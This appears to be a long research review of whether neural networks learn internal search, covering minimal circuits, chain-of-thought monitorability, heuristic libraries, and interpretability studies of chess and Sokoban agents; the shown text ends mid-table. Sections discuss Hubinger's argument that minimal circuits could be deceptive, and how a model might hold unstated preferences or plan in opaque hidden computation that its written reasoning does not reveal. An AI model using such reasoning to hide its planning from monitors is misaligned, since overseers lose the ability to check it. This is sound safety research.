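*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from an AI safety training programme, argues that networks are unlikely to use their layers to run a clean, repeated algorithm. A network with n layers that ran n steps of tree search would probably do worse than one that used the same layers for heuristics. The post compares a network to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to work through a tree of moves and relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower analysis. These decisions can resemble the results of search even if no search takes place at the time.

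Part of the post's argument rests on *superposition*, a network's ability to represent more features than it has neurons by letting their patterns of activity overlap. This lets a layer do many things at once, so a network that used its space efficiently would combine steps and compress its heuristics. A reader drew the opposite conclusion, that a layer able to do so much at once has room for a copy of some search machinery, especially machinery that improves performance on a wide variety of tasks. A reply defending the post said that copying a layer still seemed less efficient than using the space for something else, but that this was very uncertain.

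The reader is right that large networks have enough storage for the copies. Even 50 complete copies of the path-finder take only 200,000 bits, and the trillion-parameter network from the previous section can hold about 18 million times as much. The more important limits are the computation available in each pass and whether training can assemble the copies. But having room for the copies isn't enough to support the compression argument, which depends on search being shorter than the alternatives, because each copy makes search longer.

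The post makes a prediction about the knapsack problem that could help settle the matter. The problem is to choose the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. A standard method solves it for small limits first, then uses those answers for larger ones. The post predicts that networks trained on small knapsack problems will use heuristics instead of rediscovering this method. The reader who defended copying expected a network to learn the method, at least if it had more layers than the maximum weight. A contributor on the post's side said that finding the method inside a network would considerably change their view of mesa-optimization.

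The critic briefly gave up the loop argument while still writing the 2025 essay, after coming across a paper which suggested that transformers sometimes run something like gradient descent internally. In the discussion that followed, the critic conceded that genes apparently did not have the supposed advantage over network weights. One reader suggested that transformers can do this because self-attention is already close to a single step of gradient descent, so each layer has little to learn. If one such step lowers the loss, training will also reinforce it whether or not other layers do the same.

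The critic later withdrew the concession. In a note at the top of the essay, the critic writes that the result concerned an unusual variant of gradient descent in simplified one-layer transformers, trained on very particular problems. The critic thinks this doesn't refute the claim that looping optimization algorithms are generally hard to find through training.

The evidence supports a position between the critic's two views. Lutz and colleagues found an iterative solver, which shows that training can produce repeated steps when each one improves the answer. Von Oswald and colleagues go further and hypothesize that transformers' design biases them towards learning an optimization process that runs within the forward pass. Neither study shows that training can easily build a planner whose parts are useless until all are in place.

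### Could the smallest circuit be an optimizer?

In their 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues anticipated part of the objection that search takes too much computation to run inside a network. Search adds to the network's running time, so a penalty on running time should push training to do more of the optimization in advance and produce ready-made heuristics. They expected such a penalty to disfavour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on description length to favour them.

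They also offered a speculative conjecture about Boolean circuits, which consist of simple gates such as AND and OR and contain no loops. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. They conjectured that neither the smallest nor the shallowest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. The intuition is that a searching circuit uses gates on candidates that it rejects, and a circuit that computed the right answer directly would not need those gates.

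Paul Christiano had asked a related question, which was whether the fastest way to solve a problem could involve deception. A deceptive model has to do extra work to check whether training is over, so strongly penalizing running time might eliminate it. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argued that this hope could fail:

1. Suppose that, for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that performs well enough first learns a policy and then runs it. The tasks might be to classify images using a supplied set of labelled examples.
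2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the learned policy is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one larger task, whose starting state determines which of the original tasks the circuit faces.
4. A circuit meets the standard on the larger task exactly when it meets the same average standard on the original set. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for the larger task, and on some inputs it is deceptive.

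The construction works because the pressure for a small circuit applies to learning and running a policy together. The smallest circuit that does both won't necessarily learn the policy that needs the smallest circuit to run, so a guarantee about the circuit doesn't carry over to the policy it learns.

Hubinger's result depends on two assumptions, and the construction doesn't show that any tasks meet them. It also can't refute the 2019 conjecture, because the first assumption is that the smallest circuit searches for a policy, which contradicts the conjecture. A reader noticed that the proof uses nothing specific to deception or learning and would work for any property of a circuit. Hubinger agreed that the proof was more general, but said the story about learning made the proof's assumptions plausible.

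Shah, reviewing the post for a newsletter, doubted the first assumption. A circuit could identify the task and then apply the best policy for it without learning anything. People use machine learning for image recognition because they don't know how to write a direct program, but a direct program would be faster.

Hubinger replied that a circuit with built-in answers grows with the number of tasks, while a learning procedure stays the same size. For example, gradient descent can find the lowest point of any smooth bowl-shaped curve, and a table of answers for a large enough collection of curves would be larger than that procedure. Shah accepted that a table couldn't handle unlimited inputs, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to be faster than learning.

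Hubinger's reply brings back the break-even from the compression argument, now measured in gates. Suppose a stored answer takes g gates, one round of search takes s gates, and the search needs k rounds. Since a circuit can't loop, it has to contain k copies of each round, and search makes the smaller circuit only when the number of cases exceeds

N = ks/g.

If g is 200 and s is 1,000 (both invented values), a search with 50 rounds is smaller than a table once there are more than 250 cases, and a search with 5,000 rounds is smaller once there are more than 25,000. Variety can still favour search over a table, but a slow search needs much more of it. The comparison is different for depth, because a circuit can check all the entries of a table in parallel. For inputs of n bits, a table that covers every possible input is enormous but has a depth of only about n. The 2019 conjecture is therefore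 more plausible for the shallowest circuits than for the smallest.

When a reader asked how the two posts fit together, Vendrov replied that Hubinger was analysing the worst case, to see whether a time penalty could rule out deception completely. Vendrov's own claim was about typical networks, and it rejected the assumption that search is the most efficient method for modern tasks. Neither view depends on gradient descent finding minimal circuits, and Vendrov says gradient descent doesn't select for them.

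### What written reasoning changes

The limits on loops and depth apply to a single forward pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same parameters again for every token, so it can learn a step once and repeat it thousands of times as it proposes a plan, notes a problem and tries another. Written reasoning therefore removes the main obstacle that the limit on loops posed for the compression argument, as long as the model writes out the steps of its search.

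Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that transformers have to "think out loud" to solve sufficiently hard problems. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) turns this argument into a measurement. (Shah also raised the 2022 objection about how much computation search requires.) *Opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of calculations a model can carry out between intermediate results that people can read. An operation on two numbers counts as one step. Adding eight numbers counts as three steps, because a circuit can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one.

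For the largest of Google's Gemma 3 models, with 27 billion parameters, the depth is at most

11,322 + 20 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens in the text. That comes to 11,662 steps at the maximum length, and doubling the text adds only 20. But if the model writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it can run 1,000 passes in sequence, which allows more than 11 million steps in total.

A limit of 11,662 steps doesn't rule out search within a pass. The steps are elementary calculations, and each layer uses many of them, so there would be far fewer rounds of search. But a network can score many plans in parallel, and after scoring 1,024 of them, it needs only ten rounds of pairwise comparisons to find the best. The number of operations then limits how many plans it can score, and the depth limits how far it can follow the consequences of each.

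Brown-Cohen and colleagues also infer from theory that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size can't solve a general class of planning problems in which actions may have uncertain outcomes. A maze with fixed walls is easier, because short routes can be joined into longer ones in few rounds. The theory is about how difficulty grows with the size of the problem, so it doesn't rule out small plans, even when outcomes are uncertain.

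Other designs allow much longer hidden calculations. Take a network with 50 layers and 4,096 numbers to represent each token, and a text of 10,000 tokens. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give these rough comparisons:

| Design | Longest hidden chain grows as | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | layers × (log₂ tokens + log₂ numbers per token) | 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | (layers + tokens) × log₂ numbers per token | 120,000 |
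| Transformer that feeds back hidden states instead of words | the transformer's depth × number of hidden states | 13 million |

The last row assumes that all 10,000 tokens are hidden states and that people can't interpret them, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider uncertain. If a model also has a lasting memory that nobody can read, its hidden depth has no fixed limit, because the memory's contents could come from any amount of earlier computation.

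The measure depends on whether written reasoning remains readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that training on human text gives a model's reasoning its natural-language form, while training on hard problems separately pushes the reasoning to be useful. If developers greatly increase the second kind of training, the reasoning may become harder to read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) proposes a version of the measure that developers can determine before training from the model's design, training recipe and planned use. Under its definition, text can still count as rooted in natural language after any normal form of later training, including reinforcement learning.

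For models that reason in writing, the amount of computation search needs suggests that long searches will run across many passes, with each pass supplying a proposal, a judgement or the next step. It no longer shows that search is unlikely. Reinforcement learning can reward such searches directly. If a model receives one reward after writing 10,000 tokens, a method that helps at every token contributes to that reward 10,000 times, which favours general methods more than training on isolated predictions does.

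The text a model writes may show which plans it considered without fully revealing why it preferred one, because the model can judge between them within a single pass. That judgement takes much less sequential computation than the whole search, so limiting how much sequential computation a model can do without writing makes it harder to plan in secret than to hold an unstated preference.

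## Can many specialised parts be simpler than one search procedure?

The alternatives to search discussed so far are a table of answers and a crude rule with exceptions. A network could also keep a library of reusable parts and combine them differently for each task. Similarly, a cook who knows 50 techniques can make thousands of dishes without memorizing a recipe for each one or working out from first principles how heat changes food.

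### A library in bits

Suppose a network has to handle a million tasks, and each answer takes 1,000 bits to write out. A table of answers takes 10⁹ bits. Suppose the network can instead produce any answer by running three procedures from a library of 500, where each procedure in the library takes 2,000 bits to specify. The library takes 10⁶ bits. Picking one procedure out of 500 takes log₂ 500, or about 9 bits, so recording three choices takes about 27 bits per task and 2.7 × 10⁷ bits for all the tasks. The library and the recorded choices together take about 2.8 × 10⁷ bits, roughly a thirty-sixth of the table.

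Recording the choices takes up nearly all of that total. If a task's features indicate which parts it needs, one rule can replace the record of choices. The last two rows of the table below use invented figures of 50,000 bits for the rule and 10 million bits for a search procedure.

| Policy | Fixed bits | Bits per task | Total for a million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of answers | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
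| Library with recorded choices | 1,000,000 | 27 | 28,000,000 |
| Library with a rule for choosing | 1,050,000 | 0 | 1,050,000 |
| Search procedure | 10,000,000 | 0 | 10,000,000 |

Search is a hundredth as long as the table here, which is the comparison used in the compression argument. It is also shorter than the library with recorded choices once there are more than about 330,000 tasks. But it is almost ten times as long as the library with a rule, and adding tasks doesn't change this, because neither grows. More variety favours search over such a library only if the new tasks keep requiring new parts.

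The library works only because the tasks have a lot in common. Taking 500 parts three at a time, in order, gives 125 million combinations, a tiny fraction of all possible 1,000-bit answers. Search also needs tasks with common structure, so this requirement doesn't favour either approach.

### What a search procedure has to know

The maze path-finder takes only 4,000 bits because the robot receives the map as input and can easily tell whether a route reaches the end. For most tasks, a planner has to store more than that. It needs a model of the domain, to predict what each action would lead to, and a way to judge the outcomes. If the tasks fall into D domains, its total length is

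c + D(m + v),

where c is the length of the search core, m is the length of the model for one domain, and v is the length of the procedure that judges outcomes there.

With invented values of 4,000 for c, 20,000 for m, 5,000 for v and 100 domains, the total is about 2.5 million bits, and the search core is less than 0.2% of it. Giving every domain its own copy of the core would raise the total to only 2.9 million, so sharing the core saves about 14%. Describing this design as "one search procedure instead of many rules" therefore omits nearly everything the network would have to store. The library of 500 parts, spread over the same 100 domains, takes 10,000 bits per domain plus the domain's rule, which is less than half of what the search design needs.

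When there are many domains, the comparison depends mostly on whether m + v is smaller than the length of the heuristics for one domain. The answer differs between domains. The rules of chess fit on a page and checkmate is easy to recognise, but playing well by heuristics alone takes a large network. In medicine, a rule of thumb for treating a common infection is far shorter than a model of what the drug does in the body.

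Defenders of search can reply with the theorem from *General agents contain world models*, which implies that a near-optimal library must also contain the m bits in some form. Search then adds only c and v. But the theorem doesn't cover a library that performs adequately without being near-optimal, which may be all that training requires.

### When a common planner has a large advantage

A planner that works from shared knowledge can also handle combinations of circumstances that never came up in training. Suppose a country has 1,000 towns and 3,000 roads, an average of six roads per town. A map listing each road's two ends and length, at 10 bits per number, takes 90,000 bits. The map and a 4,000-bit path-finder take 94,000 bits together, and they are enough to plan all 999,000 journeys from one town to another. Storing the first road to take on each journey would need about 2.6 million bits,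 or 27 times as much.

A library of specialised parts comes much closer to the planner in size. Suppose the towns are divided into 32 districts, and each town has a sign for every other town in its district and for every other district. Each town then needs about 61 signs. The signs for all the towns take about 160,000 bits, less than twice what the planner takes, though some routes will be longer than necessary.

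The planner's advantage becomes large when roads close. The planner can leave any closed roads out of its map and recalculate, but the signs need detours. The map has only 3,000 roads, but about 4.5 million pairs of roads that could close at once. If just 1% of those pairs needed their own 50-bit detour, the detours would take more than 2 million bits.

So a shared planner helps most when many goals rely on the same knowledge and the right way to use one part depends on the others. If the parts contribute independently, a library handles new combinations just as well.

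### Stacks, bags and tables

People who expect networks to rely on heuristics may still expect them to do some search. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* quotes a remark from about 2020 in which Rohin Shah wrote that systems trained by reinforcement learning look like a collection of heuristics that correlate well with high reward. Shah expected the heuristics to become more and more general in powerful systems, but never to separate naturally into an objective, a world model and a search.

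In *Clarifying mesa-optimization* (March 2023), Marius Hobbhahn and Pierre Peigné expected "a messy stack of heuristics combined with search-like abilities". They described how a transformer might do this. Attention can narrow a large set of options to a few, and the next MLP can calculate with those. Each layer adds its results to a running record that later layers can read, so one layer could simulate a move and a later one could evaluate it. In this view, optimization inside networks grows gradually from one model to the next, with no sharp line between networks that search and networks that don't.

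Hobbhahn and Peigné expected a language model to use different circuits to suggest moves in chess and in Go, although one tree search could serve both games. If compression were the dominant pressure, training should tend to merge those circuits. A reader expected something in between, with many parts of the network sharing general problem-solving circuits, but no tree search.

The October 2024 post on bags of heuristics argues more broadly that networks generalize when they combine heuristics in ways not seen in training. It defines a heuristic as a simple local function learned from training data, such as "if the features for a dog's ears and a dog's snout are both active, raise the feature for dog". The post allows for search and planning, but argues that they too would consist of heuristics.

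Its author concedes that this is hard to refute, since a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce anything. The claim that people could understand the individual heuristics is easier to test. The author guesses that one forward pass might contain between a thousand and a million of them, and warns that researchers find simple heuristics more easily than complex structures, so the published evidence probably overstates how much of a network consists of heuristics. For the compression argument, the number of heuristics matters more than whether the network is called a bag of heuristics. A million heuristics of 2,000 bits each would be twice as long as the table in the example above, while 500 would be much shorter than the table.

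*The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (April 2026) holds that a language model can do only those tasks for which it saw "sufficiently similar" ones in training. This implies that a task's rarity should predict failure better, relative to its difficulty, for language models than for people. Its test case is chess with slightly altered rules. But if a new combination of familiar steps counts as "sufficiently similar", the theory describes a library rather than a table. Another contributor to this debate proposed in early 2026 that the entries are shallow circuits instead of answers, and that each circuit can take the output of others as its input, which also describes a library.

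In *Against LLM Reductionism* (March 2023), Erich Grunewald accepts that there is some truth in calling language models "just" lookup tables, but argues that the word "just" suggests conclusions that don't follow, such as that the models can't handle data unlike their training data. There was already evidence then that language models could learn general algorithms. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) think networks do learn algorithms, but expect these to behave like ensembles of partial programs and heuristics.

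A test with shift ciphers shows how composed heuristics can amount to a general method. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is by far the most common on the internet, so a model that relies on familiar cases should do best at 13, while a model that follows a step-by-step procedure should do best with small shifts, which take fewer steps. GPT-4, writing out its reasoning, did unusually well at 13 but also did better with small shifts than with large ones. One reader of the October 2024 post took this as evidence of a general procedure. The post's author replied that heuristics that turn a into b, b into c and so on would explain the same result if the model had a limited ability to chain them.

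Both can be right, because a few small rules applied repeatedly are an algorithm. Storing the one-place shift takes 26 entries of about 4.7 bits each, or 122 bits, while storing all 25 shifts separately takes about 3,050 bits. Repeating the one-place rule is therefore shorter and more general, but it isn't search in Vendrov's sense because it compares no alternatives. If one heuristic proposed several plans and another rated them, the combination would be search even though neither heuristic was. The library and the planner are two ends of a range, and where a network falls on it depends on which parts the network has and how it combines them.

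### Do networks reuse their parts?

A library is compact only if each part serves many tasks. *Mixture-of-experts* models may be a natural place to look for such parts, since each layer contains many separate subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them.

The experts don't divide the work neatly by subject. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) examined three models on MMLU and found that a small group of experts received most of the routing in every subject. This group seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while the other experts handled knowledge of particular subjects. That resembles a shared core with separate domain knowledge, although nothing suggests that the core is a planner. *RouterInterp* (2026) found that each expert responds to many loosely related topics.

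In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked at individual neurons in six models instead. They scored each neuron by how much it contributed to its layer's output on a given kind of text, such as mathematics, medicine or code, and selected the top 6.25%. Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58–74% of the selected neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15–24%, well above the 6.25% expected by chance. So the models have many specialised neurons and some that are reused across different kinds of text.

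The format of a task mattered as well as its subject. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with open-ended text in the same category, the overlap averaged 35%, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. This looks more like a library with specialised parts than one procedure per subject. Post-training seems to leave the library largely in place, since the ranking of neurons hardly changed between checkpoints at that stage, whereas it changed noticeably during pre-training.

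None of these studies compared training sets with different levels of diversity, so they can't show whether more varied data leads to more sharing. Their results also depend on the model's design. Developers often train routers to spread tokens evenly over the experts, and Wang and Xu's team suspect that this works against a natural tendency to centralise.

Reuse is easier to see across languages. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a summary of research by Anthropic, reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. The researchers traced a finished model, so this doesn't test the effect of training diversity either.

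### One skull, two networks

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) argue in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* that ordinary training tends to produce networks that reuse mechanisms too little. They call the result a *fractured entangled representation*, fractured because the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent interfere with each other. The opposite is a *unified factored representation*, in which each regularity appears once and separate features stay separate. They compare a fractured entangled representation to software full of copied code, and a unified factored one to software that defines each function once.

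Their main example comes from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked. A small network computed each image by turning the coordinates of every pixel into a colour. One image was a nearly symmetrical skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to draw the same skull.

The two networks produce practically identical pictures in different ways. In the bred network, symmetry appears in the early layers and later layers build on it. Changing a single weight can smoothly open the mouth. The trained network computes the two halves of the picture separately, through disorderly patterns, and symmetry appears only in the final layer. Changing one of its weights distorts the whole picture.

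This is evidence against a strong preference for short descriptions, because the layout allowed a solution that reused one half of the skull for the other, and gradient descent didn't find it. It doesn't show what training on varied tasks would do, since the network had only one image to learn. Kumar and colleagues propose training on two skulls, then four, eight and eventually trillions. The network might eventually unify its treatment of symmetry, or it might just accumulate more fractured mechanisms and score better.

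They also distinguish good representation from compression. The shortest network that draws one skull might have no separate control for the mouth, since the mouth never moves. A separate control would save bits only if training included skulls with mouths open and shut. A preference for short descriptions therefore gives a network reusable parts only to the extent that its tasks vary in the features those parts control.

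The evidence from language models is less direct. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 got such questions right. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-4 may have unified its methods of addition or may have kept separate methods that cover more cases, and its answers alone can't show which.

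In another case they describe, researchers trained a transformer on a very large set of synthetic games of Othello, a board game in which players capture lines of discs. The model learned to track the state of the board, but it used many local rules, although the real rule is short and applies everywhere. One local rule, for example, applies only when a player has just moved on a particular square and two particular neighbouring squares are occupied. Training on so many games didn't produce one unified rule, but this doesn't show whether less variety would have left the rules even more fragmented.

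Follow-up work has made networks more unified by other means. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) used the function y = |x|, whose graph is a symmetrical V. A hand-built network can set the slope of both arms with a single weight. If further training on positive inputs changes the slope from 1 to 1.1 and back, the left arm changes and returns with the right one. Networks that had learned the V by ordinary training gradually lost the left arm when this cycle was repeated, because the weights that shaped it were entangled with the others.

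Lehman and Stanley designed their unified networks by hand, took them from Picbreeder, or trained new networks to copy the internal patterns of existing unified ones. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) adds a learned penalty that pushes a network's internal patterns towards the regularity seen in Picbreeder. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes models similar to GPT-2 with most of their weights forced to zero, which the researchers argue untangles the computations. Each project added a pressure towards order without changing the variety of tasks.

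### More tasks, one map

In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) varied the number of tasks used to train small transformers. The tasks were questions about 5,075 real cities, each identified only by an arbitrary code. The seven tasks included giving the distance between two cities, finding an angle, and deciding whether two line segments cross. The models were never given coordinates, but a single map of the cities would be enough for every task.

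Park measured how similarly different models represented the cities, on a scale where 1 means the representations are identical apart from rotation and scaling. Park compared only models with no task in common, so that similarity couldn't come from learning the same task. Similarity rose sharply when models trained on two tasks instead of one, and reached about 0.85 in most of the layers tested. A model trained on all seven tasks arranged the cities in a recognisable world map. Models couldn't learn the task about crossing lines on its own, but could learn it alongside any other task.

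So more varied training did produce a more common representation here. To test whether the tasks shared it, Park invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean and taught them to the seven-task model through one task at a time. If every task used the same map, learning where a city was through one task should have helped with all the others. Learning through angles did help with the other tasks, but learning through distances helped with none of them. Mixing distance questions with another task often gave worse results than the other task alone. In those cases the model had stored the new cities away from the map it used for the old ones.

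Park suggests that a network can use a shared representation when it answers questions, while gradient descent bypasses that representation when the network learns something new. A handful of additional tasks was enough to produce the map, which is encouraging for the compression argument. But the map accounts only for m in the planner's total, not for c. Once the locations are known, the seven tasks need only geometry, so sharing knowledge of the world across tasks would help the models, but searching it would not.

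## Have networks trained on varied planning problems learned to search?

Chess, mazes and similar puzzles are a good test of the compression argument because people on both sides predicted what networks trained on them would learn. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network without built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. In 2023, in *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that networks trained on chess, mazes or the knapsack problem would learn heuristics with some aspects of optimization, rather than repeatedly apply one procedure as standard algorithms do. They said their arguments would need rethinking if networks became more recurrent.

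Researchers have since looked inside several such networks. For the compression argument, it matters whether a network compares alternatives, whether its method still works on larger or altered problems, and whether varied training is why it learned that method.

### Why strong play doesn't settle it

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine, normally combines a neural network with tree search. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the network alone has a rating of more than 2600 on the website Lichess, although it chooses each move in a single forward pass. AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go, also plays well with its tree search switched off. Hobbhahn and Peigné pointed out that such a network might be simulating moves, or might have heuristics that approximate the results of simulation.

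Leela's training makes both explanations plausible. The version that Jenner and colleagues studied learned to reproduce the choices of a tree search guided by an earlier network. That search had already compared many lines of play, so the new network could have learned many rules that usually give the same answer as the search.

Success on much larger problems doesn't settle whether a network has learned to search, either. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) trained networks on planning problems such as Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks. During training, a variant of A* solved the problems using the network's estimates of how good each action was, and the solutions then improved the estimates. After training on problems with fewer than 30 blocks, the network could solve problems with 488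 blocks without any search algorithm. But a network wouldn't need to compare plans if it had learned a simple rule that solves Blocksworld at any size: put every block on the table, then build the required stacks from the bottom up.

### Look-ahead in chess

Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of planning inside Leela's network, which has 15 layers and keeps a separate representation of each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, so that simple heuristics were unlikely to be enough. Each solution includes at least the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's next move.

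They tested whether the third move affects Leela's choice of the first. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that had a large effect on Leela's preferred move but little effect on the weaker network's. They then ran the original puzzle again, replacing the activity at one square in one layer with activity from the altered board. When they did this in layer 10 at the square where the third move would land, the average effect was large enough to cut a 50% probability of the correct first move to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would have cut it only to about 37%.

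They also found a component that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting one number in it to zero, out of about 1.5 million similar numbers in the network, was enough to lower a 50% probability to 18% or less in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a network's activity, identified the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on an untrained copy of the network.

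So Leela uses information about its own future moves, at least in difficult tactical positions. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) tested whether it also compares different lines of play, which Jenner and colleagues had not done. The test used 609 puzzles that offer two roughly equally good lines. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to choose the first move of the other, as expected if it weighs the lines by where they lead. Cruz also found traces of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, although the probe was much less accurate that far ahead.

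This mechanism is partly general, since the component that carries information back from the third move can also carry it back from the fifth. But the component matters most when the opponent has just captured on the square the player moved to, and when the line ends in checkmate. In other positions Leela relies more on other components, whereas an ordinary tree search would treat all these positions alike. Cruz concludes that the experiments can't settle whether Leela is planning or matching sophisticated patterns, and leaves tests on chess with altered rules to future work.

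More recent work shows that the look-ahead can be unreliable. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a newer Leela network processes its candidate moves along largely separate, parallel pathways, which is compatible with comparing them. In one position, however, the network gave a probability of only 28.8% to a queen move that delivered immediate checkmate, which a search just one move ahead would have found, and 35.8% to a pawn capture. They traced the checkmate's low probability to a pathway that gave too much weight to defensive considerations.

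Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, show that such errors follow a pattern. They worked out which move Leela would choose if its computation stopped after each layer, and collected 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move ranked first at some layer but not in the final output. The signs of look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described remained in these puzzles. But 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers increasingly favoured safe moves. When the researchers adjusted the network's activity near the end so that the opponent's threats influenced its choice less, it solved 72% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same adjustment gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

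When Sandmann and colleagues gave the puzzles to the tree search that generates Leela's training targets, it put an average of 93% of its weight on the correct move, so the targets don't explain Leela's mistakes. The researchers suggest that Leela learned a preference for safety that suits ordinary games and applies it even in the rare positions where safe play is wrong.

Leela therefore seems to contain both a limited look-ahead procedure and heuristics that can overrule it. Since chess positions are enormously varied, this is some evidence against the idea that a general procedure replaces heuristics once tasks become varied enough. It fits better with the idea that compression favours *some* search, because looking a few moves ahead can save storage even if many rules remain. None of these studies compares networks trained on more and less varied positions, so they can't show whether variety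 produced the look-ahead.

### Planning in Sokoban

The evidence for internal planning is stronger in Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto target squares in a walled grid. The agent can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. No short formula solves every level, and checking a solution is easy, so varied training should favour search most strongly on problems like this.

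*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned from rewards alone, with no built-in planner or model of the game. The agent trained for 250 million moves on Boxoban, a public collection of levels. Its recurrent network runs the same three layers three times before each move and applies the same weights at every square of the grid.

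The researchers trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Across the board, the predictions form connected routes from boxes to targets, and these change while the network runs. Routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network first forms an obvious route, then replaces it with a longer one when the first turns out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, its routes kept improving.

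To test whether these routes guide the agent, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activity to favour the long route. The agent walked the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer they altered. When the routes were for a box, the agent moved it along the long one in 56–81% of cases. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in about 30% of cases for walking routes and 4–32% for box routes.

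In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that the internal plan of a similar network predicts its actions about 50 steps in advance. They also report that the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute before it commits to a push.

In a follow-up, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the planning algorithm from the network's weights:

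1. The network contains grids of numbers, one number per square, that each stand for movement in one direction. A high number on a square in the "right" grid means that a box there will go right.
2. At the start of a level, the network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
3. A set of weights extends each marked path by a square or so at a time, straight ahead if possible and around a corner if not.
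4. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. These spread back along a path and erase it, so another path can take its place.
5. If two paths lead a box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the one with the higher number wins.

Fifty-nine of the grids held path information. When the researchers erased what these grids had stored from the previous step, the share of levels the agent solved fell by 58%. Doing the same to the 37 other grids lowered it by 11%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path grids lowered it by 41%. The researchers found the same main parts in four other networks trained from different random starting points.

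This network compares alternatives, mostly through local competition between paths rather than by scoring complete plans. Its method also carries over to other problems, though it sometimes needs adjustment. Bush and colleagues show examples of sensible planning in levels with extra boxes, or with walls that appear and disappear during play. The network that Taufeeque's team studied was trained on 10-by-10 grids, but it solved a 40-by-40 level after the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4. The original weights were too weak to keep such long paths stable.

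Taufeeque and colleagues present the network as proof that mesa-optimizers which act in an environment exist. It arguably meets the 2019 definition, since it searches through paths and has an internal measure of which ones are promising. That measure differs from the training reward, which deducts 0.1 for every step, because it doesn't record path length. The network usually chooses short paths only because they reach a target sooner, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. But the targets come from the current level. Like the maze path-finder, the network has no target left once the level ends, so it doesn't have the lasting goal that deceptive alignment requires.

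The network's design probably made the algorithm much easier to learn. The network applies the same weights at every square and on every pass, so it needs to store a path-extending rule only once, while an ordinary feed-forward network would need separate copies. But Bush and colleagues report some evidence of planning in a feed-forward Sokoban agent, so recurrence may be helpful but not essential.

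It is not known whether varied levels caused the planning. During training, the route representations appeared at about the same time as the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. But an agent that has trained for longer has had more practice as well as more levels, so the timing doesn't show that the variety of levels was the cause. Bush and colleagues leave the role of the environment and other training factors to future work.

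### Which graphs teach a network to search?

The best evidence on variety comes from experiments on graphs, which are sets of points joined by links. A maze is a graph whose points are junctions and whose links are corridors, so these experiments are also relevant to the prediction about mazes. Researchers can also change the training problems in them while keeping the network the same.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) describes small transformers that are given a list of one-way links, a starting point and a goal, and must output the next point on a route to the goal. A problem's difficulty is its *lookahead*, the number of steps the network must explore to be sure of the right turn. If the correct route takes six steps but the only wrong turn reaches a dead end after two, the lookahead is two. The researchers trained the same six-layer design on three kinds of graph, using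 883 million examples of each.

| Training graphs | Accuracy on new graphs |
|---|---|
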